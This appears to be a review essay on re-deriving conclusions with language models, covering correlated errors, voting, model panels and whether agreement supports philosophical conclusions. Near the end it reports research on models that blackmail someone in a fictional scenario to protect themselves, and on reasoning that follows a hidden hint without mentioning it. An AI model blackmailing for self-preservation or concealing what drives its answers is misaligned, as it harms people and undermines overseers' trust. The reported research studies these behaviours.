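Critics and step-level verifiers both read the argument they check, so a persuasive mistake in it can mislead them. Independent re-derivation avoids this by having a model start again without seeing the first attempt. We then compare only the two conclusions. If they conflict, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which one, or at what step the mistake occurred.

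The simplest way to derive a conclusion again is to sample the same model with the same prompt, but the second attempt then has nearly everything in common with the first. The four main ways to make it more different are to use another strategy, another wording of the question, another formal language, or another model. The best evidence is for using a different model of similar accuracy, but even models from different companies share many mistakes.

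Comparing conclusions cannot reveal a mistake that both attempts make. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), on debt covenants (conditions attached to loans) in US companies' annual reports, expresses this as an identity. Suppose systems a and b extract the same amount from a report. Each result is the true value T, plus an error c that both systems make, plus an error of its own:

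Z_a = T + c + e_a

Z_b = T + c + e_b

Subtracting one from the other gives

Z_a − Z_b = e_a − e_b

The shared error c cancels out, so two systems that both misread a limit of $500 million as $50 million agree just as well as two that read it correctly.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without contact, and the system uses the output that the majority of the programs produce. This method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a large experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

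Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases.

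If program i fails with probability p_i, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail on the same case is

P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i) − Σ p_i Π_(j≠i)(1 − p_j)

The second term is the chance that no program fails, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. For these programs, the formula predicts about 126 joint failures in a million cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, and in two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

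About half of the faults they found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The specification was clear about these cases, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, and programs from both universities shared the faults.

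Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. This time, the researchers traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

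Voting still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Correlated errors make a vote less reliable than it would be if the errors were independent, but it can still be much more reliable than a single attempt.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the promised gain survives. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompting strategies, and defined

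effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of one program) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of one program)

Voting over five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, an effectiveness of 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, effectiveness fell below 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompting strategy. The researchers also read the faulty code and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault, so counts of joint failures can understate how often programs share faults.

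### Another strategy

A model that works backwards from the goal might avoid a mistake it makes when working forwards. Nitarach tested this idea in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem, and a vote weighted by confidence chose the answer. Normally all eight attempts had the same prompt. To vary the approach, Nitarach changed the prompt for some attempts, telling the model to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply the standard techniques for its type.

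| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All original | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each other strategy | 40 |
| Three original, five with other strategies | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All "small cases" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "classify" | 36 |

These scores are not enough to establish Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity leads to worse performance. The 21 ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and each mix ran only once, so 38 and 40 are both within ordinary variation. The experiment does make a large gain from mixing strategies unlikely. This may be because each of the other strategies scored below the original prompt when used alone, so a mix could lose in accuracy what it gained from variety.

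Nitarach also argues that random sampling had already made the errors independent, leaving nothing for the strategies to improve. The evidence is a negative error correlation in all 19 cases where the calculation was possible. For a problem with v correct votes out of N, and p = v/N, the formula was

ρ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

If we substitute v/N for p, the right-hand side reduces to −1/(N − 1) for every value of v. This gives the paper's values of −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three. But error correlation is a pattern across problems, and a formula applied to one problem at a time can't measure it, so we don't know whether the strategies made errors less alike. The model also may not work backwards even when instructed to.

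Changing the model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, given the same number of attempts, scored 31.0 on average, about eight problems lower.

### Another wording

Rewording a question should help when the original wording caused the mistake. In Ding's test, reordering the options often changed the majority answer, so a new presentation can expose this kind of error. If the mistake comes from a misconception about the subject, the model will probably repeat it when the question is paraphrased.

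Evidence suggests that rewording the prompt has only a small effect on how correlated errors are. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes research arguing that variations in the input leave errors just as correlated and so do not raise the maximum accuracy of majority voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the correlation between nine models' errors stayed about the same under three versions of the prompt. But Kohli gave all nine models the same version each time, and so did not test giving each model a different one.

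Who does the rewording also matters. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which programmers worked from specifications in three different specification languages. One person had written all three specifications, so "independence was syntactic only", and the programs still had related faults. A model that paraphrases its own question could similarly carry a misunderstanding into every version.

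### Another formal language

Restating something in a formal language changes it more than paraphrasing does, because the writer has to build the statement from different parts. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, used this to check formal specifications, logical formulas that define exactly which program outputs are acceptable. Models now write many of these from ordinary descriptions, and a program that meets a wrong specification can pass every check and still be wrong.

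In one task, the correct output is the largest position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task. The most common version appeared eight times and allowed −1 even when such a position existed. The correct version appeared only five times, so the wrong one won the vote.

Dai and colleagues' method works as follows:

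1. The model writes ten specifications in a standard logical notation.
2. A program cuts them into fragments and uses the fragments as building blocks for two new languages. Each of the ten must be expressible in both languages, but with the blocks arranged differently.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language, starting from the original description.
4. A solver, which is software that reasons about formulas, looks for a specification in one language that is provably equivalent to one in the other. The method accepts only those.

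Two languages can arrange the formula "if p then q" differently. One might have a block for "if p then …" and a block for q, while the other has separate blocks for "if … then …", p and q. The model needs two blocks in the first language and three in the second, so it can't repeat the same structure.

To see whether this made errors less alike, the researchers measured how often pairs of wrong specifications were equivalent. On HumanEval+, which has fairly simple programming tasks, 25.2% of pairs were equivalent when both were in the standard notation and 21.9% when they were in different languages. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. These figures average results from GPT-5.4 mini and from Qwen3.6-Flash with and without its reasoning mode.

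The accepted specifications were also more often correct. With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, 50% of them passed all the tests, compared with 28% of those chosen by voting. The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting, but its main drawback was that it usually accepted nothing. It accepted a specification for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. However, many of the extra specifications that voting accepted were wrong, because the initial specifications included a correct one for only 39.2% and 13.0% of tasks.

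Using two languages was not enough by itself. When the researchers built each language from a separate half of the initial specifications but didn't require different arrangements, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms. Even the full method depends partly on the first attempts, because it builds new specifications from their fragments. Most of its false acceptances came from tasks where none of the initial specifications were correct.

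Disagreement between the languages can also reveal that a question is ambiguous. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't say what the answer should be if the word to be rotated is empty. In the standard notation, 13 of 22 valid specifications required "true" for that case and only two required "false". In one of the new languages, eight of ten required "false", and in the other all ten required "true". Each set of ten looked nearly unanimous on its own, so only the comparison showed that the question had two reasonable readings.

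### Another model

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, even though they have different weights and often different developers. The data came from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

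When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. In a regression on Helm results, the rate of matching wrong answers was about 13 percentage points higher when each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only about 2 points higher when the models had the same developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer about 7 and a shared architecture about 8. Accuracy may have this effect because good models make few simple errors, so most of their remaining mistakes are on questions with a plausible wrong option or a faulty answer key.

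Two models with different names may not provide independent evidence either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Such overlap can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

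Whether majority voting helps depends on what it is compared with. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. The vote also gave the weakest model, which was right 57.7% of the time compared with an average of about 75%, the same weight as the strongest. Its shortfall against the best model therefore comes from unequal accuracy as well as shared errors.

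They also infer that the models collectively "know" the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure is weak evidence, because if all 15 models had guessed at random among the four options, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions.

### How much is a panel worth?

Kohli's panel of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

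Kohli calculated that nine models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy if they had voted independently, even allowing for some items being harder than others. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that figure, even though some of them used the answer key. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is far better than the panel's overall accuracy. If the votes had been independent, unanimous answers would almost always have been right.

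Some of these errors may be matters of convention, because people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended, as a group, to see contradictions where most people saw none. This would count as a shared error by Kohli's measure even if some of the models' readings were defensible.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten open models that judged which of two responses was better, with votes equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In one example with 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses, a test that treated every vote as independent gave z = 2.03, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, but treating each pair as a single observation gave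 z = 1.52, well below it.

### When every model fails

The correlation between pairs of models doesn't fully determine what a larger group will do. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: models that are wrong | none | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Case B: models that are wrong | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

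In both cases, any two models are wrong together on exactly one question, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the majority is wrong on three questions in case A and on only one in case B. Every model gets that one question in case B wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers can get it right.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β and notes that no vote or other selection among the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and each of m models fails independently on the rest with probability α. Then

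β = π + (1 − π)α^m

With π = 0.05 and α = 0.2, three models fail together on 5.8% of questions. Adding more models brings this rate closer to 5%, but never below it.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 330 competition problems from MATH-500, every model got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on about 2%. The gap between the observed and predicted rates grew with the number of models, as we'd expect if no model can solve some of the questions, though 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

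Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures, because in a large group some model is likely to pick the right option by luck. On 79 four-option science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options and had a panel of five models grade the free answers, every model was wrong on ten of the 79 questions (12.7%).

But models can all be wrong and still give different answers, so comparing them can reveal a problem. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) counted only cases where four models from different families gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of 530 mathematics problems and on six of 198 GPQA questions. In two of the six, the models were right and the grading program had failed to recognise their answer. In the other four, the error came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had applied. Unanimity among good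 models from different families can therefore be strong evidence on questions of this kind.

### Different but less accurate

Since a more different model may also be a worse one, it can share more errors with the first model even if the correlation is lower. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, make this precise for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

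FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we'd expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both models have an error rate of 20% and ρ is 0.36, they share an error on 9.8% of false claims. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one that lowers ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the replacement has an error rate of 30%, the figure rises to 10.8%, even with ρ at 0.26.

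The researchers tested 15 open models with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

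Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. Applied to the models' written verdicts, and after a correction for their tendency to say yes, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct answer without the key.

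### Which changes reduce shared error?

Chen first tested voting in all 455 possible trios from 15 models, regardless of the models' accuracy. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. Chen then chose six models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among three samples from the best model, compared with 0.42 between different models. Voting over three different models was 2.7 points more accurate than voting over the three samples. On MATH-500, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

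| Change | Effect on shared error | Effect on accuracy, and other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy (Nitarach) | Unknown | No clear gain from mixing. Used alone, the three strategies in the mix solved 0.3 to 3.3 fewer problems out of 50 |
| Wording (Kohli) | Little change when all models got the new wording | The panel still did not clearly beat its best member |
| Formal language, HumanEval+ (Dai and colleagues) | Matching pairs of wrong answers fell from 25.2% to 21.9% | More accepted answers were correct, but the method accepted none for 70% of tasks |
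| Formal language, LiveCodeBench (Dai and colleagues) | Fell from 10.1% to 5.7% | As above, but none for 91% of tasks |
| Model from another family (Gorbett and colleagues) | Correlation fell by 0.07 to 0.10, but shared errors hardly changed | Depends on the second model's accuracy |
| Model of similar accuracy (Chen) | Correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.42 | Gain of 2.7 points with three votes |

The rows use different measures, so we can't rank the changes directly from them. The gain from a model of similar accuracy is about what the formula for effective votes predicts. Lowering ρ from 0.80 to 0.42 makes three attempts worth about 1.6 independent votes instead of 1.2. A second formal language can also make errors less alike, but only where the question can be formalised and software can check whether two answers are equivalent, which rules out most philosophical arguments.

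Someone re-deriving an important conclusion should therefore choose the second model mainly for its accuracy, and prefer one from another family when several are about equally accurate. Changing the wording or strategy takes little effort and is worth doing if it doesn't make the attempt worse. If the results differ, it's worth checking whether the question is ambiguous before deciding which attempt is wrong.

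## What does agreement between attempts show about a philosophical conclusion?

Without an answer key, nobody can count how often attempts at a conceptual question agree on a wrong answer. Agreement is evidence for a conclusion only to the extent that the attempts would have been likely to disagree if the conclusion were false. It is often doubtful that current language models would disagree in that case, because their training has so much in common. Resampling can still show, without an answer key, whether a model's conclusion is stable and which steps it depends on.

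### Counting philosophical answers

Philosophical answers are usually paragraphs with conditions. Someone has to sort them into categories before counting them, and the choice of categories can change which answer is most common. Suppose we ask a model twelve times whether eating meat is wrong. Five answers are "wrong", four are "permissible", and three are "wrong only if the meat comes from factory farms". With these three categories, "wrong" is the most common answer. If the categories are "always wrong" and "sometimes permissible", then "sometimes permissible" is more common, by seven to five.

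Even people find the sorting hard. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one condition the models' replies were free-form, and two people sorted 100 of them, many of them deliberately ambiguous, into five verdicts such as "narrator at fault" and "no one at fault". They chose the same verdict for only 66% of the replies, though they agreed on 89% when the question was just whether the narrator was to blame.

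Fixed options avoid the sorting but change the answers. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when the prompt demanded a verdict, but in 9% when they replied freely. In another 21% of the free replies, they gave no verdict at all. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), an informal test of ten models, similarly reports that models usually hedge when asked which jobs are morally best, but give definite answers if the prompt adds that people disagree and asks them to pick one anyway. A vote over such answers may record a preference that the model would not otherwise have expressed.

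### How much is unanimity worth?

Suppose the answers are easy to count and all ten samples endorse a claim. Bayes' theorem gives the effect this should have on our confidence:

odds after = odds before × P(unanimity if the claim is true) / P(unanimity if the claim is false)

If the model has a 90% chance of endorsing the claim in all ten attempts when the claim is true, and an 80% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance before seeing ten endorsements should raise that to about 53%.

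Agreement among ten independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be far more informative. All ten would endorse a true claim with probability 0.6¹⁰ and a false one with probability 0.4¹⁰. The ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises a 50% chance that the claim is true to 98%. Even one such judge multiplies the odds by 1.5, which is more than the model's ten votes do together. Taking a hundred samples from the model would hardly help, because a model with a settled view will be unanimous about as often in a hundred samples as in ten.

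On the same figures, unanimity changes the odds little because it is likely whether the claim is true or false. A lack of unanimity is more informative. It has probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so it halves the odds and lowers a 50% probability to 33%.

The figures 0.9 and 0.8 are invented, and the real ones are unknown. But we can often learn something about the second by asking what else might lead a model to endorse the claim. If most of its training text takes that side, or its developers rewarded that kind of answer, it would probably endorse the claim even if it were false. Agreement on a conclusion that goes against both influences would be stronger evidence.

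### What philosophers say about dependent agreement

Philosophers had discussed the same problem for human opinion. Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), holds that the number of people who share a belief is little evidence for it unless they reached it independently. If a thousand people believe something because one teacher told them, their agreement is roughly as much evidence as the teacher's opinion alone.

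Jennifer Lackey disagrees in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), arguing that another person's agreement can add evidence even when their belief depends on someone else's, provided they exercise some judgement of their own. A doctor's agreement with a colleague's diagnosis adds evidence if she has compared it with what she knows and would have objected had it looked wrong. This fits the Bayesian calculation, where the source of a belief matters only if it changes the chance that its holder would have rejected the claim if it were false.

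Two samples from one model are an odd case for this debate because the second never sees the first and so doesn't copy it, but also has no separate knowledge that might lead it to object. A different model that reads an argument is less independent in one way, but it is closer to Lackey's doctor if it can reject what it reads.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann prove a version of the jury theorem that allows for common causes. Larger groups do better than smaller ones but remain fallible, because all the voters may face the same misleading evidence. This is why no number of votes could raise the model in the earlier example above 75%. For philosophy, the corresponding limit is the share of questions on which the models' common training points toward the truth, and nobody knows what that share is.

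### The case for convergence

Some people are nevertheless hopeful, including the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The post starts from the claim that people already know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of a past. Philosophers also seem to have learned that some once-respected theories are false, such as logical positivism, which held roughly that a statement has meaning only if logic or observation can settle it.

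Evolution produced a general ability to reason that turned out to work on philosophical questions, even though it did not select people for getting philosophy right. If that can happen by accident, developers who deliberately aim at philosophical competence might do better. The post gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

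The post suggests training several different AIs to reason well about philosophy, with graders assessing the quality of their reasoning rather than their conclusions, and then trusting the conclusions the AIs agree on. It argues, "If they were getting at the truth, one should expect them to converge."

This is reasonable, but it covers only half of the Bayesian ratio. Truth-seeking reasoners would probably converge, but so would reasoners that had absorbed the same mistake. Bentham's Bulldog also raises the possibility that excellent reasoners might never converge. Careful reflection may only make a set of beliefs more consistent, so a Kantian and a utilitarian could both reason flawlessly and still disagree because they started from different intuitions.

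### Choosing methods by their record

The post's most promising plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, and tries to get around the missing answer key. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, it has three stages:

1. Train several very capable AIs to follow different rules of reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions, some might prefer simple theories to a close fit with the data, and some might trust judgements about particular cases over general principles.
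2. Test them on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Put philosophical questions to those with the best record.

Shulman explains the idea in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. His rules include familiar safeguards, such as stating a hypothesis before collecting data, or asking whether we would judge a case the same way if the political sides were reversed. He wants the rules to be few and simple, so that nobody can build the answers they want into them. Developers would also test the rules against an AI trained to deceive while appearing to follow them. To practice on hard questions, they could give an AI only what people knew in 1900 and see whether its methods pointed toward quantum mechanics.

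Shulman also expects that if rival political parties trained AIs to predict the world accurately, the AIs would give the same answers. He compares this to how scientists of every religion agree about when dinosaurs lived, even though their religions have incompatible creation stories. Part of what looks like disagreement about values would then disappear, because such disputes often include factual claims. For example, one argument for keeping women out of certain professions was that women didn't want to enter them, which can be checked.

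This is a better plan than sampling one model many times. If AIs with different rules agree, the agreement can't come from shared rules, so they are less likely to be agreeing on a falsehood. But a good record on checkable questions may not show that an AI is reliable on other questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that success in science may mostly depend on favoring simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may require starting with the right intuitions. AIs with different rules could also forecast elections equally well and still disagree about whether it is good to create happy people, and their records would then give no reason to prefer either set of rules.

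Bentham's Bulldog replies that if success elsewhere can't give us confidence in an AI's philosophy, it is hard to see what could. A reader commenting on Forethought's site answers that we can also check directly whether the rules seem plausible for philosophy. Another comment proposes adding philosophical questions whose answers we are already confident about. That would help, but whoever chooses those questions builds in a view of how philosophy works.

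A third comment raises a doubt about the analogy with human knowledge. We are confident that there are stars beyond the visible universe because this follows from physical theories that people have tested extensively elsewhere. It is less clear what tested theory could support ethical conclusions in the same way. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it means that even the best examples of unverifiable knowledge may depend on verification.

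### How alike are models' views?

Whether shared training could explain convergence is partly an empirical question. Models do seem to agree with one another more than philosophers do. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers about their views. The models often agreed on questions that divide philosophers. They also tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat.

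In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models from six developers 42 questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and reality, ten times each. The questions offered 119 positions. On about half of these, all eight models agreed every time. That half includes positions that every model rejected, which makes unanimity easier to reach. There are also no human results for comparison. The models disagreed most on a handful of topics, including whether morality has a transcendent source and whether mechanistic explanations suffice.

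The same study contains some direct evidence that training can give models a common outlook. On a separate questionnaire, the eight models as a group rated the world as less good, safe and alive than people do. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored in the human range on these three scales. Afterwards it scored lower. This is only one model family, but the change seems unlikely to be a discovery about the world. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that models with common data and training methods "are not independent draws".

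Models also understate disagreement when they imitate philosophers. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and had them answer as each one would. The philosophers' real answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the imitations. The models tended to give specialists the stereotypical views of their field. This is a reason not to substitute a panel of simulated philosophers for a real one, though it doesn't measure the models' own opinions.

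*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of uniformity, used open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, rather than philosophical questions. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 requests and measured similarity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining models may therefore add less diversity than it appears to.

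However, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of response pairs with clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8, only because they answered the same request. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real uniformity probably remains. The criticism matters even more for philosophy, because a measure of overall similarity can't show whether two essays agree. Two essays on abortion can use the same terms, discuss the same cases and reach opposite conclusions.

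Other evidence suggests that models are not completely uniform. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of conflicts. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from a small sample, that models from different developers give systematically different weight to values such as loyalty.

Agreement on a verdict can hide disagreement about the reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people's and models' judgements on 500 moral cases. Even when the verdicts matched, people and models gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. A verdict is better supported if several considerations lead to it independently. But a model may choose the verdict first and find reasons afterwards, and then the variety of those reasons adds no support.

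### How far does wording move them?

In their main experiment, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether moral verdicts stay the same after changes that shouldn't matter. They changed the story in 2,939 conflicts and the instructions in a smaller sample. The first row of the table gives the share of conflicts on which three identical runs did not all produce the same verdict, and the other rows give the share of verdicts that changed.

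| What changed | Four models | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| The model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| The instructions move to the system message, which precedes the conversation | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| The model replies freely | 55.0% | 47.0% |

Repeated sampling is a weak test of stability because a model's verdicts can be consistent under one prompt and change under another. GPT-4.1 repeated its verdict on 96% of conflicts, but moving the same instructions to another place changed 39% of its verdicts (a rough figure, based on 100 conflicts). The four reasoning models in the study were not much steadier, changing 19% of their verdicts when the instructions changed, though these models are now old.

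Prompts can also shift a model's broader philosophical outlook. In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the 119 positions and raised support for determinism and for the view that truth is relative. Long conversations between two copies of a model increased support for moral relativism. None of these prompts contained new evidence about free will or ethics to justify the changes.

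Testing with paraphrases alone can miss this kind of sensitivity. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) notes that a model can seem robust to paraphrase and formatting while its moral stance still depends on whether a proposal is worded positively or negatively.

Some changes of wording should change the answer, though. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares moral ratings of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and one to free rightfully convicted prisoners. People rated the second as much less moral, while the models' ratings stayed about the same because they didn't reflect the change in meaning.

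### Finding the steps that a conclusion depends on

Resampling from points within a chain can show which of its steps affect the conclusion. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a method that works sentence by sentence:

1. Keep the chain up to and including a chosen sentence, and sample 100 continuations.
2. Remove that sentence and sample 100 more, so that the model writes something else in its place.
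3. From the second set, discard continuations whose replacement sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If p(a) is the share of answer a without the sentence, and q(a) its share with the sentence, then

importance = Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

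Suppose an argument about population ethics includes the sentence "Nobody is harmed by not being created." Of the continuations, 85% conclude that we have no duty to create happy people when the sentence is included, and 45% do when a different sentence replaces it. The sentence's importance is 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.85) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.15), or about 0.43. If the second figure were 83%, the importance would be about 0.0015, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 continuations. We can calculate both values without knowing whether there is such a duty.

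Bogdan and colleagues tested the method on 20 chains by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In one chain, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary ones. In the 13th sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. (The first digit has a leading zero in binary, which doesn't count.)

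A model may bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later, which makes the idea look less important than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the reasoning, and measured the effect of its absence. They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which reasoning models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, so the stated motive apparently did little to cause the decision. Statements that planned the blackmail had more effect.

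A philosophical argument could have the same defect. If a model reaches the argument's conclusion equally often without the main premise, that premise isn't why the model reached it. The premise may still be true and the argument valid, but the model's confidence in the conclusion isn't evidence that the confidence came from the argument.

Some influences are too spread out to find this way. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and picked chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening part of each chain to a prompt without the hint. The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible. A user's obvious preference could gradually tilt a philosophical argument in the same way.

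The method also needs conclusions that vary. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If a model always reaches the same conclusion, every sentence scores close to zero, even those the written argument clearly needs, because the model gets to that conclusion another way without them. Both studies also used answers or decisions that were easy to classify. Neither applied the method to philosophy, where free-text conclusions would again have to be sorted.

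### What stability and instability show

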